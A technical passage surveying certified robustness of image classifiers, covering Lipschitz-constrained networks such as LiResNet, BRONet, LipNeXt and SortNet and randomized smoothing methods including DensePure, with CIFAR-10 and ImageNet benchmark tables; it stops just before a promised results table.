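SortNet and its relatives take a different approach from bound propagation and fix in advance how far a network's output can move for a given change in its input. The limit holds for every image, so a certificate follows directly from the scores the network already computes.

### The Lipschitz certificate

Let F(x) be the list of class scores for an image x. The Lipschitz constant L of F in the l2 norm is the smallest number for which

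‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

holds for every image x and every change δ. An attacker who wants to change the label has to close the margin M between the top score and the runner-up. The smallest change that does so lowers the top score by M/2 and raises the runner-up by M/2, which moves the list of scores by √((M/2)² + (M/2)²) = M/√2. A perturbation δ moves the scores by at most L‖δ‖₂, so the label cannot change as long as

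‖δ‖₂ < M/(L√2).

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives an image scores of 3.1 for cat, 2.6 for dog and less for everything else. The margin is 0.5, so the certified radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. Papers on these networks usually report certified accuracy at l2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. If the image does show a cat, it counts towards certified accuracy at the first two radii but not at the third.

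The calculation takes only the single forward pass that classifies the image. But a large margin guarantees little robustness unless L is small. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks. In an ordinary 56-layer network, the margin starts at 10.2 but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

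### Why the layers should preserve length

Finding the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so researchers multiply the constants of its layers to get an upper bound. The constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector.

In ordinary networks the product is usually far too high, because the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they change nothing, so their true joint constant is 1, but each has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. With ten such pairs in a row, the product exceeds a million, and the certified radius is more than a million times too small.

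Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. They satisfy WᵀW = I, so they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. All their singular values are 1, and a chain of them has a joint constant of exactly 1, the same as the product of their individual constants. A certificate only needs the largest singular value to be at most 1, but *LipSSD* (2026) explains that singular values below 1 would weaken the training gradient as it passes through the network.

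Most of these networks also use MaxMin activations instead of ReLU. A ReLU never stretches distances, but it maps −1 and −2 to the same value, which erases the difference between them. MaxMin takes values in pairs and outputs the larger one first, so it only reorders them. The bound is still somewhat loose, because a layer with fewer outputs than inputs cannot preserve every length, as *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes, and because L describes the worst case over all inputs, while a network may be much less sensitive near a particular image. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at comparable radii.

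### Ways to build the layers

A normal gradient step makes an orthogonal matrix no longer orthogonal, so most methods train an unconstrained matrix V and compute the layer from it. Two of them use A = V − Vᵀ, which changes sign when transposed.

- Cayley (2021) sets W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which is orthogonal for every V. For a convolution, a Fourier transform first splits the operation into a separate matrix multiplication for each spatial frequency, and the formula then applies to each matrix.
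- SOC, or skew orthogonal convolution (2021), uses the matrix exponential W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, with repeated convolutions in place of the powers. The computation stops after a few terms, so the layer can stretch its input slightly.
- AOL, the almost-orthogonal layer (2022), sets W = V D^(−1/2), where D is a diagonal matrix with the row sums of |VᵀV|. This rescaling rules out stretching but does not make W exactly orthogonal, though training tends to bring it close.
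- SLL (2023) subtracts a correction from a copy of the input, x − 2V D⁻¹ReLU(Vᵀx + b), with a D similar to AOL's. The activation is part of the layer.
- LiResNet (2023) adds the output of one convolution to its input, x + Wx, with no activation in between. The training loss keeps the constant of this block low instead of fixing it.
- BRO, the block reflector orthogonal layer (2025), sets W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, where V has fewer columns than rows. W reverses the directions that the columns of V span and leaves all perpendicular directions alone.

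LiResNet, introduced in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023), made deep networks practical. The paper showed that fast bounds for conventional residual blocks, which add the output of several layers to their input, are loose. The simple bound on a block's Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the constant of those layers. If the layers compute −0.5x, the bound is 1.5, although the block as a whole only halves its input. The LiResNet block is linear, so it amounts to the single matrix I + W, and its constant is the largest singular value of that matrix.

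The choice among these formulas affects the score less than the number of papers about them suggests. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) kept the LiResNet design, the loss and the training images fixed and changed only the type of convolution. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 was 78.3% with BRO, 78.2% with SOC, 78.1% with LiResNet's own layers, 77.7% with Cayley and 76.8% with SLL. LOT, a 2022 method, scored lowest, at 76.4%. It needs so much memory that only two of its layers fitted, compared with 12 for BRO.

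BRO's advantages are mainly practical. It needs no iterative approximation, such as a truncated series, and it uses less time and memory than LOT. The code must also implement the formulas correctly. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) found in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* that the public implementation of SLL violated its own Lipschitz limit, and they worked out a correction after contacting its developers.

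### Losses that enlarge the margin

A network with L = 1 can still have margins close to zero, so training has to widen them. GloRo (2021) adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2·L·ε. In the example above, at ε = 108/255, the artificial class scores 2.6 + 0.6 = 3.2, which is higher than the cat's 3.1. The loss therefore treats the image as an error until the margin is large enough for a certificate. AOL's loss subtracts an offset from the true class's score before computing the cross-entropy, and adds a "temperature" that puts more emphasis on large radii but lowers clean accuracy. EMMA, introduced with LiResNet, raises the scores of all the wrong classes at once, by amounts adapted to each image.

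These networks can distribute only a limited amount of margin across images, because their scores cannot vary quickly. According to Hu and colleagues' 2024 paper, even the larger LiResNet models could not overfit the CIFAR-10 training set, which ordinary networks overfit easily. The logit annealing loss of Lai and colleagues therefore gives less weight to images that already have large margins. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with plain cross-entropy to 0.284. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose from 70.2% to 70.6% at a radius of 36/255 but fell from 43.0% to 42.5% at 108/255.

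### LipNeXt

Computing orthogonal matrices from unconstrained ones slows every training step, and Fourier transforms slow it further. This extra computation kept most Lipschitz networks below 100 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) removed both operations.

LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix X itself and updates it by multiplication,

X ← X exp(Δ),

where Δ is the part of the gradient step that points along the set of orthogonal matrices. Δ changes sign when transposed, so exp(Δ) is orthogonal, and so is the product. In two dimensions, exp(Δ) is simply a rotation by a small angle. If the angle is 0.01 radians and the optimizer adds the step instead, using I + Δ, every vector grows by a factor of 1.00005. After 10,000 such steps it would be 65% too long.

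Computing the exact exponential takes a lot of computation, but the steps are small because large networks need low learning rates. LipNeXt therefore uses I + Δ + Δ²/2 for the smallest steps and adds further terms for larger ones. In the two-dimensional example, the Δ²/2 term cuts the error after 10,000 steps to about one part in 80,000. The optimizer also replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each pass through the training data. A second stabilizer periodically returns to an earlier matrix and retraces half of the accumulated steps from there. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3% without the correction to the nearest orthogonal matrix, and to 72.4% without the second stabilizer.

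The other change concerns convolutions, which let a network combine neighbouring pixels. The LipNeXt paper proves that a convolution acting on a single channel, with the image edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution just shifts the image, possibly with its sign reversed. Averaging two neighbouring pixels, by contrast, turns an alternating pattern of 1 and −1 into zeros and so erases it. (Cayley and BRO convolutions can do more than shift because they mix several channels.)

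LipNeXt therefore uses shifts instead of learned kernels. Each block does the following:

1. It adds a learned value for each position, so that the network can tell positions apart.
2. An orthogonal matrix R mixes the channels at each position.
3. A sixteenth of the channels move one position up, and equal shares move down, left and right. The other three quarters stay in place.
4. Rᵀ reverses the first mixing, and another orthogonal matrix mixes the channels again.
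5. The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged.

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped to 53.6% without any shifts and to 67.4% with shifts in all channels. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel removes information about where features were.

LipNeXt consists almost entirely of ordinary matrix multiplications, which run well in 16-bit arithmetic on current chips, though rounding errors at this low precision could affect the certificates. On eight H100 processors, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while the 86-million-parameter BRONet, built from BRO layers, takes 10.5 minutes. The largest LipNeXt has about two billion parameters.

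### The l2 record and the effect of generated images

The next table shows how deterministic certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen at an l2 radius of 36/255. Since 2023 many of the best scores have relied on extra training images from diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures step by step. The table lists these scores separately.

| Year | Network | Without generated images | With generated images |
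|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GloRo | 58.4% | – |
| 2021 | Cayley | 61.4% | – |
| 2022 | LOT | 64.5% | – |
| 2023 | LiResNet | 66.9% | 70.1% |
| 2024 | LiResNet with extra dense layers | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| 2025 | BRONet | 70.6% | 78.3% |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 73.2% | 81.7% |

The highest certified accuracy rose by 23.3 percentage points from GloRo to LipNeXt, but by only 14.8 points without generated images. LipNeXt's highest scores with and without generated images also come from networks of different sizes. With 256 million parameters, generated images raised certified accuracy from 73.2% to 79.2%, and doubling the network's size added another 2.5 points.

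The eight-point jump in 2024 came from changes to both the network and its training images. Hu and colleagues started from a LiResNet that already used generated images. Adding eight large dense layers gained 3.4 points, making the dense layers orthogonal and giving them residual connections gained 2.2, and using more and better generated images gained 2.5. Trained on real images alone, however, the final network scored only 2.3 points more than the LiResNet of 2023. The additional capacity seems to help mainly when there are enough training images.

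For the 2024 network, the researchers trained a diffusion model on the CIFAR-10 training set and discarded the 20% of generated images for which a separate classifier had the lowest confidence in the intended label. Mixing the remaining generated images with real ones made a large difference.

| Real to generated images in each batch | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|
| Real images only | 69.2% |
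| 1 to 1 | 76.5% |
| 1 to 2 | 77.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 78.1% |
| Generated images only | 75.4% |

Generated images alone worked better than real ones alone. Hu and colleagues suggest that generated images are easier to classify on average, so the network uses less of its limited capacity on outliers and images close to the boundary between classes. The filter also adds some outside knowledge, because its classifier was trained on 940 million other photographs, but filtering added only 0.4 points in a direct comparison.

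Other architectures benefit as well. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports higher certified accuracy for all four networks tested, including 69.05% for LOT at 36/255. There may be little room for much larger gains of this kind, because they would require far more training images. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert in which certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about five points with each doubling of the training set.

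Progress has also been much slower at larger radii. With generated images, LipNeXt leads the best BRO network by 3.4 points at 36/255 but by only 1.3 points at 108/255 (55.8% against 54.5%). Without generated images, the highest score at 108/255 is still AOL's 49.0% from 2022. The LipNeXt network that leads at 36/255 scores 43.3% at 108/255, but its clean accuracy is 85.0%, compared with AOL's 71.6%.

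Part of the shortfall at larger radii comes from the proofs. Hu and colleagues tested their 2024 network with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. At a radius of 36/255, accuracy under attack was 82.3%, 4.2 points above certified accuracy. At 108/255, it was 69.6%, 16.1 points above the certified 53.5%. A tighter certificate might close part of that larger gap.

On ImageNet, the first fast deterministic results date from 2023.

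| Network | Generated images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet (2023) | no | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| LiResNet with extra dense layers (2024) | yes | 38.3% | not reported |
| BRONet (2025) | no | 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet (2025) | yes | 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters (2026) | no | 41.2% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt is 3.6 points ahead of BRONet trained without generated images, using more than 20 times as many parameters. It is half a point ahead of BRONet trained with generated images. The two LipNeXt scores come from separate networks, each trained for one radius, with clean accuracies of 57.0% and 41.0%. Randomized smoothing reaches much higher scores at radius 1, but its certificates are probabilistic.

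As of December 2026, LipNeXt still appears to hold the deterministic l2 record. The October survey by Brau and colleagues covers no newer architecture, and work since LipNeXt, such as *LipSSD* from July, applies orthogonal layers to object detection rather than to these benchmarks.

### Does LipNeXt keep improving with size?

Hu and colleagues describe LipNeXt's gains as non-saturating. They tested this on 400 randomly selected ImageNet classes at radius 1. In the table below, each model has twice as many parameters as the one above it.

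| Width, with 32 layers | Certified | Number of layers, at width 2,048 | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 22.9% | 8 | 22.4% |
| 1,456 | 24.5% | 16 | 24.7% |
| 2,048 | 26.2% | 32 | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 28.2% | 64 | 26.9% |
| 4,096 | 30.0% | 128 | 26.8% |

Each doubling of width improved results by 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of a slowdown. The gains from added depth shrank from 2.3 points to 0.7, and going from 64 to 128 layers brought no improvement. With the parameter count fixed at a billion, 32 layers worked best. The description is therefore accurate for width, within the tested range.

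This steady growth is still slow. On all 1,000 classes, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points of certified accuracy at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255. If each doubling continued to add 1.3 points, reaching 30% at radius 1 would take more than 100 billion parameters. Larger networks also need more data. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, quadrupling LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by two points but lowered it at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Even larger networks had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset.

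### Distance networks for the l-infinity norm

l2 certificates don't help much at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. To cover it on CIFAR-10, an l2 certificate would need a radius of about 1.74, four times the largest in the usual l2 comparisons. The best deterministic scores at 8/255 come from networks with a Lipschitz limit in the l-infinity norm.

The obvious design, an ordinary network with restricted weights, works badly. The absolute values of the weights in each sum must add up to at most 1, so that the sum cannot magnify an l-infinity change. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) explains why this is a problem. Suppose a network has to decide whether any of d black-or-white pixels is white. When one pixel turns from black to white, a weighted sum that treats all pixels alike changes by only 1/d, so the margin is tiny. The maximum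 of the pixels changes from 0 to 1.

Adding layers does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that for this task, and for any other yes-or-no function of black-or-white pixels that depends only on how many are white, there are datasets on which no such network can certify a radius above 1/(2d), although a radius of 1/2 is possible. For an image with d = 3,072 values, 1/(2d) is about 0.00016, roughly 200 times smaller than 8/255. The theorem does not limit the certified radius on CIFAR-10, which is not one of the constructed datasets, but it is consistent with these networks' poor results in practice.

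An l-infinity-distance network replaces the weighted sum with a distance. Each neuron computes

y = max |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b,

where the maximum runs over all its inputs. If every input moves by at most ε, so does y, whatever the weights w are. The same holds for a whole stack of such layers. Each class score can then change by at most ε and the margin by at most 2ε, which gives a certified radius of half the margin.

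SortNet, from the same paper, generalizes this neuron. It adds a bias to each input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest and sums them with weights (1 − ρ), (1 − ρ)ρ, (1 − ρ)ρ² and so on. With ρ = 0, only the maximum counts, and the neuron is a distance neuron again. With ρ = 0.5, the largest value gets a weight of one half and the next a quarter. Sorting thousands of values for every neuron would be slow, so during training SortNet drops each input at random with probability ρ and takes the maximum of the rest. The largest value survives with probability 1 − ρ, and the second largest becomes the maximum with probability ρ(1 − ρ), so the average of this maximum over random drops equals the weighted sum.

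SortNet certifies 40.39% of CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 41.78% with generated training images. The best network trained with bound propagation, the AD-CERT model of Melis and colleagues, reaches 35.84%. De Palma calls Lipschitz methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at this radius and leaves the radius out of a comparison of recent gains for ReLU networks.

The most likely reason for the lead is that a distance network keeps its bounds under control without giving anything up. IBP training has to shrink weights and switch neurons off, whereas in a distance network an uncertainty of ε stays at ε through any number of layers. Distance neurons can also compute max(x, y), a function on which the usual relaxations of ReLU networks fail. For x and y between 0 and 1, a single neuron computes it as max(|x + 1|, |y + 1|) − 1.

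However, the architecture alone was not enough. The first distance network certified 35.42% at 8/255 in 2021, barely more than the 34.97% from the best IBP training that year. The score rose to 40.06% in 2022 after researchers improved the training of the same kind of network, and SortNet's more general neurons added only 0.33 points.

The advantage also disappears at small radii. A version of SortNet with a small ordinary network on top certifies 56.94% of CIFAR-10 at 2/255, about eight points less than AD-CERT. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, it certifies 18.18%, while bound-propagation methods exceed 27%. At these radii, ReLU networks rely less on IBP in training, which leaves their weights much less constrained.

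## Randomized smoothing and its scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

At an l2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, the best Lipschitz network certifies 22.4% of images, while randomized smoothing has reached 67.0%. Smoothing also limits how fast the output can change, but it does not restrict the network. The network classifies many noisy copies of an image, and the share of copies assigned to each class changes slowly as the image changes, even if the network is erratic. Smoothing therefore works with networks far too large for any other kind of certificate. Because the shares are estimates, each certificate can be wrong, usually with a probability of at most 0.1%.

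### The theorem and why it holds

Let f be an ordinary network, called the base classifier. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ adds an independent, normally distributed number to each value in the image x. The smoothed classifier outputs the class that f chooses most often on such noisy copies. Let p_A be the probability of that class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within an l2 radius of

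R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. If σ is 0.5 and f classifies 97.7% of the noisy copies as a cat, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

The theorem holds for any base classifier f, so the proof has to cover the worst one that returns "cat" with probability p_A on noisy copies of x. Adding a perturbation δ to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies by δ. The ratio of new to old density at a point depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore returns "cat" at the points that lose the largest share of their density, which are those furthest in the direction opposite to δ, and another label everywhere else. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on hypothesis tests,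 makes this precise. The classifier's decision boundary is a plane perpendicular to δ.

Only the distance along δ now matters, and the noise in that direction is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The "cat" side must contain a fraction p_A of this distribution, so the plane lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x, which is 1 in the example. After a shift of 0.5, the worst classifier still answers "cat" 84.1% of the time, and after a shift of 1, the vote is tied.

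This radius is much larger than the one Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues had earlier derived from differential privacy, and Cohen and colleagues proved that it is the best possible. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same p_A loses its majority, so certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about f than its vote share.

The general form of the theorem also uses p_B, the probability of the runner-up class, and gives a radius of σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). Treating all the other classes as one gives the simpler formula. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the general form can certify an image even when the winning class has less than half of the votes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 45% and p_B = 10%, it gives a radius of 0.29, while the simpler formula gives none. The simpler formula is still the usual choice because it needs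 only one estimated probability.

### From votes to a radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a one-sided Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A. This is the value of p_A at which a count at least this high would have a probability of only 0.1%.
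4. If the bound is above 50%, put it into the formula and output the candidate with its radius. Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs new copies because the class that won the first vote may have won by chance, and reusing those votes would overstate its share.

The next table works through the last two steps for σ = 0.5.

| Votes for the candidate, out of 100,000 | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius |
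|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 |
| 99,900 | 99.865% | 1.50 |
| 99,000 | 98.90% | 1.15 |
| 90,000 | 89.7% | 0.63 |
| 60,000 | 59.5% | 0.12 |
| 50,400 | 49.9% | abstain |

The first row gives the largest radius that the procedure can output with 100,000 samples, which is 3.81σ. Even if f returns "cat" for every possible input, so that the true radius is infinite, 100,000 unanimous votes only show that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/100,000), or 99.993%. The maximum radius is 3.20σ with 10,000 samples and 4.35σ with a million. Doubling it from 3.81σ would take about 500 trillion samples.

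### The choice of noise level

The radius is proportional to σ, but a larger σ also hides more of the image, which lowers p_A. The next table shows both effects for an ImageNet classifier that Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tested with 10,000 samples per image in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). The column headings from 0.5 to 3 are certified radii.

| σ | Ceiling | Clean | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
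|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 3.20 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

Each score drops to zero once the radius exceeds the ceiling. This classifier can certify inputs at radius 2 only at the highest noise level, which lowers its clean accuracy by 17 points compared with σ = 0.5.

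Papers usually test these three noise levels and report the best score at each radius. The 71.1% at radius 0.5 and the 29.5% at radius 2 thus belong to different smoothed classifiers, and no single one has both. (The summary table of Cohen and colleagues lists σ = 0.5 as the best choice for their ImageNet score at radius 2, although the ceiling for that noise level is 1.91. This appears to be a slip for σ = 1, since later papers list the score with the lower clean accuracy of the σ = 1 network.)

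### Training the base classifier on noise

An ordinary network performs badly on noisy images because it has never seen any. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy copies of the training images. Later methods kept the theorem and the sampling procedure and changed the training:

- SmoothAdv, by Hadi Salman and colleagues (2019), applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. It searches for a perturbation that lowers the average score of the correct class over several noisy copies, then trains on noisy copies of the perturbed image.
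- MACER (2020) uses no attack and adjusts the weights to enlarge an estimate of the certified radius directly.
- Consistency regularization (2020) adds a penalty to the loss for every noisy copy whose class probabilities differ from the average over all copies. A second penalty discourages an average that is spread over many classes.
- Ensembles (2021) average the outputs of several networks before each vote, which reduces the effect of the noise on any one of them.

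Averaging several networks helps because it makes the correct class's lead vary less from one noisy copy to the next. Suppose a single network's lead has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The lead is positive for 84.1% of the copies, so the certified radius is σ. Averaging four such networks with independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.5. The lead is then positive for 97.7% of the copies, and the radius doubles. Real networks make similar errors on the same noisy copy, so the gain in practice is much smaller.

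| Method | CIFAR-10, radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 1 | ImageNet, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (2019) | 22% | 37% | 19% |
| SmoothAdv (2019) | 38.3% | 42–45% | 26–28% |
| MACER (2020) | 38.0% | 43% | 25% |
| Consistency regularization (2020) | 37.8% | 44% | 24% |
| Ensemble (2021) | 38.8% | 44.6% | 28.6% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity (2021) | 39.8% | 44.4% | 30.4% |

SmoothAdv's ImageNet scores are given as ranges because the papers that quote them report different numbers. On CIFAR-10, almost all of the gain came within a year of the original result. SmoothAdv added 16 points, and the next two years of work added 1.5 more. With additional unlabelled images, SmoothAdv had already reached 39.6%, which the main public table rounds to 40%.

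In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) found that several of these newer methods raised the share of correct votes on easy images and lowered it on hard ones, compared with plain training on noisy images. Plain training still had the highest clean accuracy, and the other methods overtook it only at larger radii.

### Removing the noise with a diffusion model

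In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed a different approach, denoised smoothing, which cleans the noisy copy before classifying it, using denoisers they trained themselves. The certificate remains valid because the theorem applies to any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a network. The method's certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was only 33%, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues.

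Carlini and colleagues replaced the denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model. Training such a model involves mixing images with Gaussian noise in varying proportions and asking the model to recover the original. At time step t, the mixture is

√α_t × image + √(1 − α_t) × noise,

where α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. Dividing by √α_t turns this into the image plus noise of variance (1 − α_t)/α_t, so smoothing with standard deviation σ corresponds to the time step at which

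σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

When σ is 0.5 on the diffusion model's own pixel scale, the matching time step t has α_t = 0.8. The method multiplies the noisy copy of the image by √0.8, runs the diffusion model once at that time step, and passes the denoised image to an ordinary classifier.

Carlini and colleagues found that a single step of a diffusion model gives a blurry but mostly faithful image, while the full process, which adds a little fresh noise after each step, fills in sharp details that may belong to another class. They also found that, at σ = 0.5, a classifier recognized 72.3% of the CIFAR-10 images cleaned by a model trained on the full range of noise levels, compared with 60.1% of those cleaned by a model trained only on that level.

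On ImageNet, this method reached 54.3% certified accuracy at radius 1, about ten points above the best ensemble, without training any new network. But it also used a much stronger classifier than the ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, that Cohen and colleagues used. Carlini and colleagues' classifier had 305 million parameters, was pretrained on a larger image collection, and was applied to the output of a diffusion model with 552 million parameters. At radius 2, their 29.5% was slightly below the diversity-trained ensemble's 30.4%, and at radius 3 the gap widened to 13.1% against 23.4%. They suggest that under heavy noise, the diffusion model generates content from other classes.

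The method did not set a record at radius 1 on CIFAR-10 either. The off-the-shelf version reached 32.1% certified accuracy, and fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised this to 35.5%. A smaller classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 36.4% after the same fine-tuning, so the extra pretraining data did not help at this radius.

### DensePure and a check of its scores

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) returns to denoising in several steps and uses the randomness of that process. For each noisy copy, it runs the diffusion model 40 times with different random seeds, for ten steps each. An ordinary classifier labels the 40 cleaned images, and the most frequent label becomes that copy's vote. This makes the base classifier random, which the theorem allows.

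Xiao and colleagues explain the design with a result about an ideal diffusion model, whose outputs follow the distribution of natural images, weighted towards those close to the noisy input. A single output may belong to the wrong class, but most of a large number of outputs should have the correct label if images of the correct class are common near the input. Their tests on ImageNet support this explanation. More denoising steps raised certified accuracy when the label was chosen by a vote over 40 outputs. Without the vote, more steps lowered certified accuracy, as Carlini and colleagues had also found.

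DensePure certified 67.0% of ImageNet images at radius 1 and 42.2% at radius 2, the highest scores in the main public table. These figures come from 500 test images, with 10,000 noisy copies of each. Certifying each image took four million runs of the diffusion model, 400 times as many as the single-step method needs. On CIFAR-10, DensePure certified 37.4% of 500 test images at radius 1, using 100,000 noisy copies of each.

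DensePure's gain over Carlini's method is smaller than the difference between their published scores. When Xiao and colleagues ran Carlini's method themselves with the same diffusion model and classifier as DensePure, it certified 59.8% at radius 1 and 31.0% at radius 2, compared with the original 54.3% and 29.5%. DensePure beat these new results by 7.2 points at radius 1 and 11.2 at radius 2, compared with 12.7 points over the original scores at both radii.

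### Results from 2025 and 2026

The highest CIFAR-10 score at radius 1 among these methods comes from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They start from the error that a single denoising step leaves behind. The cleaned image equals

x + σ × (true noise − estimated noise),

so a poor estimate of the noise gives the classifier an image unlike those it learned from, and the error grows with σ. Fine-tuning on randomly denoised images, as Carlini and colleagues did, mostly covers typical errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues instead adjust the noise with a gradient step that raises the classifier's loss, and fine-tune on the resulting bad cases.

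The method certified 46.6% of 500 CIFAR-10 test images at radius 1, using 10,000 samples. Fine-tuning on random noise gave 42.8% in the same set-up, so the adversarial noise accounts for 3.8 points, and the rest of the lead over older results comes from other differences in the model or its training. The 2024 LiResNet with extra dense layers, a deterministic method, is listed at 35.1% at this radius, so smoothing has a much smaller lead on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet.

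On ImageNet, Hedayatnia and colleagues report 64% at radius 1 and 40% at radius 2, but they tested only 100 images. Their gain over ordinary fine-tuning at radius 2, from 39% to 40%, is therefore a difference of one image. They also leave DensePure out of their ImageNet comparison, although its scores are higher at both radii. The next table lists the ImageNet results with their test conditions. The standard errors reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of test images.

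| Method | Test images | Samples per image | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 500 | 100,000 | 37% ± 2.2 | 19% ± 1.8 |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 54.3% ± 1.6 | 29.5% ± 1.4 |
| DensePure (2022) | 500 | 10,000 | 67.0% ± 2.1 | 42.2% ± 2.2 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 100 | 10,000 | 64% ± 4.8 | 40% ± 4.9 |

The rise from 2019 to DensePure is far too large to be due to chance, but the last two rows cannot be ranked with any confidence.

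*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (April 2026) reports much higher scores in the l1 norm. Its method needs far less sampling because it calculates how noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network. On CIFAR-10, it scores 82.0% at an l1 radius of 1 and 76.1% at a radius of 3, compared with 59.4% and 29.2% for the best earlier smoothing method in the paper's comparison. These scores are comparable with sampled certificates only if the radius allows for the error of the linear approximation. A network can behave quite differently from its linear approximation, and the score falls by only 5.9 points as the radius triples, which is a reason to check that the radius allows for this error before ranking the method with the others.

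### Different noise for different images

The best noise level differs from image to image. An easily recognized image may keep a nearly unanimous vote at σ = 1 and gain a large radius, while a harder one may be recognizable only at σ = 0.25. Simply choosing σ separately for each image would break the certificate, because the theorem applies only to votes taken at the same noise level, and an attacker's perturbation could change the choice of σ.

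In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) proved that the certificate remains valid when the noise level varies between images, as long as it is constant within the certified ball. Their proof uses another form of the smoothing theorem, similar to the Lipschitz certificates, in which Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance for any base classifier. This bound holds separately for each fixed σ, so the σ assigned to images outside the ball does not affect the certificate.

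Dual Randomized Smoothing certifies the choice of noise with a second smoothed classifier. It works in three steps:

1. A network called the variance estimator votes on noisy copies of the image to select σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The vote also gives a radius within which the selection cannot change.
2. The main classifier votes on copies with the selected noise, which gives a label and a second radius.
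3. The final certificate uses the smaller of the two radii.

Either vote can produce a false certificate, so each is allotted half of the permitted 0.1% error. With 100,000 samples, this split lowers the largest certifiable radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. The procedure takes about 60% longer than ordinary smoothing.

To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues measure the certified radius of each training image at every noise level on the list. The estimator learns from these radii, so training penalizes a wrong choice less if it slightly reduces the radius than if it loses the certificate. They then fine-tune the main classifier on the noise levels that the estimator selects.

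The next table gives their ImageNet results. Multiscale is an earlier variable-noise method that tries several noise levels and keeps the largest one that yields a certificate.

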